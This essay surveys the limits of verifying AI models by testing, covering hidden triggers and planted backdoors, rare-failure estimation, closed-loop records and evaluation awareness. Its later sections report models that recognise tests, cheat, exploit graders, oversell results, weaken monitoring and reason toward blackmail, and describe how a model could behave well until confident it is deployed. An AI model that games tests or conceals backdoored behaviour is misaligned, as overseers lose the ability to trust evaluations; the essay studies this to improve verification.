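### From a world model to a prediction

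A developer who has recovered the transition probabilities can predict how a competent agent will pursue a new goal in the same environment. Predicting what the agent will do if the environment changes is harder. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities may not show which of two variables causes the other. An agent can pursue new goals without learning the causal direction, but it may need to learn it to cope with a change that affects only one of the variables.

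*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here, as an example of the problem.

The AI picks the treatment with the better average result among the patients it has seen. Of every five patients, two naturally have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B helps both of them and treatment A helps one. Each treatment helps one of the other three.

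Now every patient starts taking a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three respond to A or B in that condition, so the AI could believe almost anything about them. Here are two world models that fit all the data:

| Share of patients helped | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients as recorded | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Everyone on the second drug, first world model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
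| Everyone on the second drug, second world model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would lack the same combinations.

The data narrow B's expected lead to between −0.4 and 0.8. Patients with naturally healthy blood pressure give B a lead equal to one-fifth of all patients, and the remaining three-fifths of patients could add or subtract up to 0.6. The AI's choice becomes predictable when the known lead exceeds the share of patients whose response is unknown. If nine in ten patients had naturally healthy blood pressure, a known lead of more than a tenth of all patients would be enough.

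Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and the lower limit on B's lead falls:

- If the AI's beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55.
- If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded one in at least 90 percent of the cases recorded as healthy, the limit is −0.64.
- If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, the limit is −1, and the observers can't rule out either treatment.

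Data from more environments can narrow the range. In this example, a trial that put every patient on the second drug would settle the question if the AI also learned from the results. Running such a trial corresponds to planning a route to an untested direction.

Some questions about an agent's beliefs cannot be answered by observing its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness. They prove that observers can never establish this, even approximately, from the AI's behaviour in the environment it learned from.

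### Narrowing down the goal

So far the tester has known the agent's goal. If they know neither the goal nor the world model, the same behaviour can have different explanations. A robot that never enters the kitchen may believe the door is locked, or it may have no use for anything inside. The either-or method has the same weakness, because it assumes the agent pursues the goal the tester sets. An agent with another aim might turn left for reasons unrelated to the door.

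If the environment is known, the tester can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for each state, but one environment is usually not enough to determine the rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose a series of environments and watch the same agent in each. In one example, the agent can reach either of two rewarding states, $x$ and $y$. When $y$ is 4 steps away, the agent prefers it only if $x$ is at least 11 steps away. If the agent values a reward 10 percent less for each step of delay, $y$ must be worth between $0.9^7$ and $0.9^6$ times as much as $x$, or roughly half.

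If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. For a hundred states and an error of 0.01, the base-2 logarithm is about 13. No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the rewards, because doubling every reward changes none of the agent's choices. A verifier can ignore this ambiguity, just as they can ignore a swap of two hidden neurons. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also infers the reward from several tasks, with the aim of generalising to new ones, whereas most earlier work aimed only to imitate behaviour in the observed environments.

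No developer can build every environment. An agent may also misunderstand the ones they do build, and its false belief can then look like an unusual preference. The logarithmic scaling also depends on the agent's reward function staying the same. If the agent pursues one goal in the experimenter's environments and another when a particular condition holds, thirteen well-chosen experiments that never meet that condition will identify the first goal precisely but miss the second.

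## Behaviour that depends on a rare or hidden condition

An agent that switches goals when a particular condition holds resembles the machines that Edward Moore analysed in 1956. These have a finite number of internal states, and they change state and give an output each time someone presses a button. One of them works like a combination lock, and until someone enters the right sequence, nobody can tell it from a box that does nothing. Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results.

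A lock with $n$ states and $d$ buttons has $d^{n-1}$ possible combinations, and the tester must be ready to try them all, as Yannakakis explains in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*. With ten states and ten buttons, that is a billion combinations. If the tester has a specification to compare the machine with, and the machine has a reliable reset button and no more states than the specification, a test whose length grows like $dn^3$ will expose any difference. In this example, that is on the order of 10,000 button presses. Each state beyond the specification multiplies the length by $d$, because the extra states could form a lock, so six extra states make the test a million times as long. A large language model has so many possible internal states that counting them gives no useful limit on the length of a test.

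To rule out every hidden trigger, a tester would need a separate feature for each possible one, equal to 1 if it appears in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ triggers of five tokens. A very long prompt can contain about 100,000 of them, so covering them all takes at least $10^{20}$ prompts. The model's actual rule may use only one of these features, but the tester doesn't know which one to excite.

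A long list of candidates can be manageable. In the setting Chatzikiriakos and colleagues studied, the evidence needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidate systems. Such slow growth is possible when a typical probe gives evidence against many false candidates at once. But trying a wrong combination rules out only that combination, so a million possible combinations can take a million tries.

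### What a clean record of random tests shows

A tester can estimate how often the model fails on inputs drawn at random from some source without finding the combination. If a fraction $p$ of those inputs cause a failure, the chance that $n$ random tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. When $p = 3/n$, this is about $e^{-3}$, or 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

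The rule needs no feature map and no limit on the number of directions, so it holds even for a combination lock. However, it bounds only the average failure rate. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail on 300,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean tests.

The rule also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If some kinds of input are up to $\kappa$ times as common in deployment, the limit on the failure rate rises to $3\kappa/n$. For a user who always left OpenAI's Nerdy setting on, $\kappa$ was 40, so 3,000 clean tests would leave a possible failure rate of up to 4 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

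### Triggers that are rarer in testing than in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves lower limits on a tester's error when a condition is much rarer in tests than in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car that encountered snow in very few of its tests but is used by a customer who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and $\delta$ the share of deployment inputs that do. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The tester has to estimate the average harm in deployment. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent. Their average harm in deployment differs by at least $\delta L$, but with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ all $m$ random tests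 miss the trigger, and the records then look the same. For at least one of the two models, the tester's expected error is therefore at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

which is at least $\frac{5}{24}\delta L$ when $m\varepsilon \le 1/6$.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million and the developer runs 100,000 tests. Then $m\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the expected error is at least about $0.21\,\delta L$. The developer would need about 4.6 million tests to have a 99 percent chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

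A slightly more careful version of the proof doubles the constant in this bound, so the expected error is at least $0.45\,\delta L$. A tester who ran no tests and guessed halfway between the two models would be off by $0.5\,\delta L$. Running 100,000 tests therefore reduces the error by at most a tenth.

This theorem covers testers who draw their inputs at random. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. For testers who choose each query in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound. It uses a model whose trigger inputs are scattered so randomly that every query, however cleverly chosen, hits one with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected error is then at least

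$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same numbers, this is about $0.0000002\,L$. The large factor $\delta$ no longer appears, because triggers scattered in this way are on average just as rare in deployment. This theorem guarantees less as the trigger gets rarer. A one-in-a-million trigger would still appear about a thousand times in a day with a billion requests.

### Triggers protected by a secret

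Srivastava uses cryptography to create a large gap between testing and deployment, even when testers choose their queries. The construction relies on a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a trigger, and producing a trigger requires the key. Every deployment input contains a trigger, but no efficient tester without the key can find one.

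An ordinary password would also produce the large gap, so Srivastava seems wrong to conclude that the gap depends on limits to the tester's computing power. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular random 20-digit number, and the people who use it know the number. A tester who doesn't know it faces $10^{20}$ possibilities, and a faster computer doesn't reduce the number of queries. This is the same problem as Moore's lock, except that the users know the combination. The cryptography does allow a different trigger for each input, so that one leaked example doesn't reveal the rest.

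Srivastava contrasts this construction with one in *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022), where a dishonest party trains the model. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, that party can plant a hidden trigger during training that efficient testers can't find by querying the finished model. A developer who buys a model or outsources its training can't rule out such a trigger with more queries, and needs some control over how the model was trained.

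None of these theorems shows that an honestly trained model is likely to contain such a trigger, as Srivastava acknowledges. Somebody normally has to put a secret password into a model, whereas a condition like snow arises by accident and usually has a description that somebody could think of.

Srivastava's last theorem is more optimistic. It gives the tester a probe, a tool that reads the model's internals and guesses whether the trigger is active. If $\gamma$ measures the probe's quality (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), the tester can estimate the harm in deployment to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a chance of error of at most $\eta$, from

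$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\log\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many again from testing. With a perfect probe, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, that is about 990,000 of each.

But with samples from deployment, the tester could measure the harm on each one and take the average, without needing the probe. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, shows that about 18,000 samples would be enough. The theorem's advantage over black-box testing therefore comes from the deployment samples. The proof also has a gap. It treats the estimated harm on triggered inputs as an average over all the test samples, but at a frequency of one in a million, 990,000 test samples would contain about one triggered input.

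### Models that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a perfect test record establishes about a model's alignment, meaning whether it follows the intended norms everywhere. In one example, a simulated agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Guardrails line the bridge over the lava in all 1,000 test layouts, but half the layouts in deployment have none.

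If every test layout has guardrails, three kinds of agent could pass every test. One avoids lava everywhere. Another navigates by the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the safe route when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for layouts with guardrails. Testing on a few layouts without guardrails would probably distinguish the agents, but the tester would have to think of doing so.

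The theorem is that passing a finite set of tests identifies only a class of models that behave identically on those tests. It assumes that the tester sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories, that a model may respond to cues that differ between testing and use, and that two models exist that agree on the tested histories but differ elsewhere. The last assumption is nearly the conclusion, so the theorem adds little to what Moore proved in 1956. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and does not claim that behavioural tests are uninformative.

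Van Waarde and colleagues showed that data can be enough to verify a property of a system even when they aren't enough to identify the system. A developer therefore needs to rule out the dangerous models that fit the test results, but doesn't need to narrow the candidates to a single model. More tests of the same kind can't rule those models out, so the developer needs either tests of a new kind or a justified assumption about how behaviour on tested inputs relates to behaviour on the rest.

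### Forecasting from near misses

One such assumption is that rare failures come with near misses. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test set to predict the highest values among many more prompts.

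They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it. In the example below, the first two rows are measurements from 1,000 prompts, and the rest are forecasts.

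| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they reach |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.000001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

The first two probabilities are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplied the exponent by two thirds. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts does the same. No prompt in the test set came close to producing the failure reliably, but among a million prompts the developer should expect one that produces it about once in fifteen tries.

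Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and the tail method again had much smaller errors.

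These forecasts extended to at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect longer forecasts to work too, but checking one would take millions or billions of prompts. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and say that attackers who adapt to the model could break that assumption.

Suppose a password makes the model fail every time, while any other prompt, however similar, has a negligible chance of causing the failure. If the test sample doesn't include the password, the ten highest scores contain no information about it, and the forecast will underestimate the risk. The method is better suited to failures that training has suppressed but not removed, which probably include most jailbreaks.

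### Making a rare event common

The probability of eliciting a behaviour can be too small to measure by repeated sampling. If it is one in a billion, a tester would need about $10^{11}$ samples to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent of its value.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The tester samples from an altered model that produces the event often, then weights each occurrence by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under the original model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights until the event becomes common, with a penalty that keeps the two models similar in other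 respects.

The experiments used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the event was that a particular token appears somewhere in the output. Such an event can happen in many ways, and its true probability can be calculated with little compute by adding up next-token probabilities. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used for the adjustment. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples each had a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. These estimates are rough, but accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

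However, the altered model's outputs can miss a route to the event, just as test inputs can miss a direction. Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, each with a probability of $10^{-9}$, and the altered model raises the first to one half but leaves the second unchanged. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain only the first kind. The estimate will be close to $10^{-9}$, half the true value, with too little scatter to reveal the error. If the second way had a probability of $10^{-5}$, the estimate would be the same and ten thousand times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of stability can look good while the samples miss whole routes.

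The method also needs a training signal that points towards every important route. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any output that contains a delete command, since every such failure includes one. Finding a signal is harder for a failure that nobody has described.

Other methods have had more trouble with very rare events. Yang and colleagues report that an approach by Angell and others, which steers the model's activations, saved a factor of 10 to 20 at probabilities around $10^{-4}$. Another approach, by Dorman and others, which repeatedly modifies sampled texts, produced no examples of events with known probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on short story openings, estimates guided by the model's internal activity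 averaged between 2.8 and 4.9 in 100,000, depending on the settings, for one event with a probability of 4.4 in 100,000. The reported spread was larger than the estimate in every case.

All these methods hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's own randomness leads to a failure. That estimate is useful for an agent that will run the same task a billion times, but the methods don't test for triggers in prompts that nobody has tried.

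### Estimating from the network's internals

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a particular rare token is a small language model's most likely next token on random prompts. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the token. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

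The second approach appeals to verifiers because it can give an estimate above zero without any example of the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) extends this approach with a method called splitting. The tester starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates new ones around them, and repeats. If each round keeps the closest tenth, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$.

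Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts for each kind of text, so the rarest tokens appeared only about four times. Importance sampling often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's activation method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was more accurate on average, but its estimates were more scattered and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these underestimates to a fitted distribution that didn't match the real activations in the tails.

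A method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure is less accurate but may be safer when a missed failure would be catastrophic. In either case, the estimate depends on a distribution fitted to the network's activity on ordinary prompts. If a trigger puts the network in a state unlike any it reaches on those prompts, the data provide no evidence for the probability that the distribution assigns to that state.

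*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to avoid relying on samples of the model's behaviour. A program would use the weights and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the developer would then train the model to reduce that probability. ARC already has a method for networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. It calculates the averages, variances and higher statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, and is more efficient than sampling.

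Estimation is harder for trained networks because training builds structure into the weights, and the estimator must account for that structure. The ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Most cryptographers also believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient reader could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Reading network weights scrambled this way would be no better than black-box testing. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the structure form during training.

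*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, describes a difficulty in estimating how often a model will receive inputs that make it fail. Suppose the weights show that a model will fail on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each of these properties appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is 0.0002, 25 million times as high. The weights may not reveal which probability is right, because that depends on what people write.

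The essay also describes a trigger for which even a perfect estimate of the risk would be useless. A model could behave well until its prompt contains the prime factors of a particular very large number that nobody can yet factorise. The correct factors have an astronomically low probability under any distribution of prompts that a tester could write down today, so the estimated risk would be tiny. That estimate would be correct for the distribution, but it would stop being relevant once somebody factorised the number.

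### Proofs that cover every input

A formal proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, however rare the input, so it does not rely on probabilities. If the set contains a trigger that breaks the property, no valid proof of it exists for that set.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. Its output is

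$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\,x_2-x_1).$$

Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and the output can't exceed 2. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs without running the network.

The true maximum is 1, because the two terms can't both be positive. The simple calculation therefore can't prove that the output stays below 1.5, although it does. Considering the cases $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ separately gives the correct maximum, since one term is zero in each case. But every hidden unit can double the number of cases, so a thousand units can produce up to $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$). Practical methods merge or discard most cases, which can make the bounds too loose to prove the claim.

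The developer also has to define the property and the input set mathematically. This is easy when proving that no slight change to a given photograph alters a classifier's answer, a standard use of such proofs. It's much harder for "the model never helps anyone plan a crime". The ARC researcher says ARC's plan still lacks, among other things, a mathematically well-defined measure of good behaviour.

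A narrower claim may be easier to state, for example that an agent never assigns a probability above 0.001 to a delete command unless its instructions contain a specific authorisation code. To prove this, the developer would have to cover every text that could come before the command, including web pages, files and the agent's own earlier output. A proof limited to prompts of up to 100 tokens would not cover a trigger on page three of an email attachment.

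## When the tester does not choose the inputs

After release, other people and machines choose the inputs. A user may upload an email attachment without having read as far as the trigger on page three.

Ordinary users bring tasks and circumstances that no tester thought of, and some continue one conversation for weeks. Attackers look for poorly tested regions, much as a tester exploring actively would, but they need only one failure. Tools return web pages, files and error messages written by people who may never have heard of the model. Two agents that each slightly exaggerate the other's last message can take a conversation far from where it began. The model's own outputs also become part of its history, so an odd sentence early in a task can lead to a situation that no test included.

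Attackers weaken the error bound the most. In the lopsided example with 900, 99 and 1 probes, an attacker who sends only inputs along the third feature raises the coverage ratio $\kappa$ to 1,000.

Testers can collect records of real use, which contain the inputs that people actually send. The inputs in these records depend on the model's outputs, and control engineers have long known that this dependence can make a record much less informative than it looks.

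### What a record of normal use leaves out

Suppose a coding agent works under a human reviewer. Let $x$ be the size of the errors in its work and $u$ the reviewer's correction, so that

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t.$$

Here $a$ is the share of the errors that the agent would carry into the next step on its own, $b$ is the effect of a correction, and $w$ stands for new mistakes. If the reviewer always corrects in proportion to the errors, then $u_t = -Kx_t$ and

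$$x_{t+1} = (a - bK)\,x_t + w_t.$$

The record determines only $a - bK$, however long it is, because the feature vectors $(x, -Kx)$ all lie on one line. The same thing happened when the parent pushed the swing in proportion to its speed. Estimating a system from records like this is called closed-loop identification.

With $K = 0.7$, suppose the record shows that errors halve at each step. Here are three agents that fit, with the factor by which errors change per step:

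| Agent | Usual reviewer ($K = 0.7$) | Half as strict ($K = 0.35$) | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5,\ b = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a = 1.2,\ b = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| $a = 1.9,\ b = 2$ | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The first agent corrects its own mistakes and does not respond to the reviewer. The second makes its mistakes worse, and only the reviewer stops them from growing. If a customer runs the agents for ten steps without a reviewer, an error shrinks to a thousandth of its size with the first agent and grows sixfold with the second.

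The developer can separate $a$ from $b$ by changing the feedback. If errors shrink to 0.8 of their size per step when the reviewer uses $K = 0.4$, then $a - 0.4b = 0.8$. Together with $a - 0.7b = 0.5$, this gives $b = 1$ and $a = 1.2$. The reviewer can also add a small random amount to every correction. The standard error of $b$ is then the size of the noise divided by the size of the random part and by the square root of the number of corrections. If the random part is a tenth as large as the noise, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 corrections.

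An agent's ordinary environment contains many such loops. Users stop asking for things the agent does badly, permission systems block some commands, and colleagues fix mistakes before they spread. These improve the agent's record without showing how it would behave if the environment changed.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model grade 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling, such as declaring a job complete after deleting a test that the agent couldn't fix, and for weakening monitoring or review without permission. In a public collection of sessions, severe cases of each occurred in just under 2 percent of sessions. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, severe overselling occurred in 0.1 percent and severe weakening of monitoring or review in 0.0 percent. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data, because each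 model was used in a different, non-random subset of the sessions. The same caution applies to comparing the two collections, which may differ in their models, tasks and supervision. A company that works differently from both groups can't tell which collection's rates are closer to its own.

### Tests that the model recognises

Tests and real use may also differ in whether the model internally represents its situation as a test. Let $e$ be 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose the model's tendency to misbehave is $b + c\,e$. If $e = 1$ in every test, the tests determine only $b + c$, but the tendency in real use, where $e = 0$, is $b$. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can therefore leave a feature direction unexcited. A test that the model mistakes for real use is useful because it also has $e = 0$, and so measures $b$.

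*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models and people can tell tests from real use. Its measure was the AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Random guessing would score 0.5, the best model scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

At that level, the model still mistook many tests for real use. If the ratings of tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 puts about a quarter of the tests on the real-use side of the midpoint between the two averages. An AUC of 0.99 would put only 5 percent there. If 10,000 tests are clean but the model classified only 500 of them as real use, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the failure rate in situations it classifies as real, not the 0.03 percent that 10,000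 tests would give. Even that bound is optimistic, because those 500 tests are not a random sample. The tests that look most real are probably the ones with the least incentive to misbehave.

Awareness seems to have grown since. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* looked for it in the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that it increased with size along a power law. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported a rise from 1–2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

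The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

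These figures come from cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a verifier needs to know $c$. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. A model that fully complied would have $c = 0$, but tests in which $e$ is always 1 can't confirm that.

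The 43 percent also doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real use. If the model suspected a test in 43 percent of real conversations too, it would be no more suspicious in tests than in real use, and its tests would cover both values of $e$ in the same proportions as real use. To check whether this is the case, a developer needs to take the same measurement on real traffic.

A model's written remarks about being tested are weaker evidence still. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many but mentioned fewer. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the best the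 company has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Test results do not always make a model look better than it is in real use, even though one might expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests.

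They then changed what the models knew about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and stating the true objective moved the success rate in the opposite direction from stating a false one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. However, this correlation covers only six models, and the real situations that seem comparable to the tests may be easier. Changing what the models were told provides better evidence, but it shows what affects test scores rather than what caused the original gap.

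*The Evaluative Other*, Gravity7's essay on evaluation awareness, reports that Google DeepMind researchers found something similar with Gemini. The model behaved less ethically when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In one case it reasoned that blackmail was obviously the puzzle's solution.

A single feature $e$ is therefore too crude. "Someone is testing my safety", "someone is testing my skill" and "this is a game" can have different effects, and a tester would have to vary them separately. Until someone does, a developer can't treat a test result as either a best case or a worst case for real use.

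### Changing what the model believes

The direct way to excite this direction is to change the model's belief and keep everything else in the scenario the same. Testers can change the belief through the prompt, the model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed the prompt. The scenario offered the model an obvious chance to cheat, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with one extra sentence, which described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

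| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 1.2 for the older model and nearly 7 for the newer one. This fits the OpenAI result better than it may seem, because the sentence also contains a hint about the objective.

The same post describes a benchmark of such scenarios on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental flaws in the grader of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often, and that the newer one mainly avoids the recognisable traps. If so, a developer who tested only with traps would see a threefold improvement that users would hardly notice. The work took a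 couple of days and used one scenario for the main comparison, and the post calls the results very tentative.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have given mixed results. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced the behaviour. But Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting or deleting test-aware sentences partway through the reasoning had only a limited effect on open-weight models. These sentences may result from a belief the model has already formed, so deleting them would leave the belief in place.

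A tester can use activation steering to directly change the model's belief that it is being tested. They record a layer's average activity on tests and on real conversations, subtract the second average from the first to get a vector, and subtract some multiple of that vector from the layer's activity while the model runs. If the model then misbehaves more, its good test results depended at least partly on something along that direction, though not necessarily on awareness of being tested. Test scenarios tend to contain more danger and temptation than real conversations, so the vector may also carry some of the model's alertness to harm, and subtracting it could make an honest model careless. A tester can check for this by building the vector from pairs of scenarios that are equally dangerous and differ only in how artificial they look, and by comparing its effect with that of random vectors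 of the same length.

*Deployment Awareness*, an essay on models' ability to recognise real use, raises a harder objection. A misaligned model can behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real, so it doesn't need to recognise tests. Suppose it misbehaves only when it is at least 99 percent sure. If steering raises its confidence from 50 percent to 90 percent, the tester sees no change and may conclude that the model's beliefs don't affect its behaviour. The tester has put some energy into that direction, but not enough to reach the threshold where the behaviour changes.

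Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model can never be sure whether it is being tested. This moves the deployment inputs closer to the test inputs instead of the reverse. It is so far only a proposal, and it gets harder as agents gain access to live news, real customers and bank accounts, which are hard to fake and easy for the model to check.

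### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has instead built tests from real use, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes. It takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer in place of the old one. Ordinary test prompts are often deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often a failure will occur in use. They may also miss new kinds of misbehaviour in the candidate model, and the model may recognise them as tests. Replayed conversations should help with all three problems. OpenAI has extended the method to agents that use tools, and says the method has already exposed blind spots in traditional tests and influenced release decisions.

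If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failure, the failure rate on conversations like last month's is below 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence. Because the prompts are real, what the model infers about its situation should also be close to what it would infer in use, unless an outdated date or an implausible tool result reveals the test.

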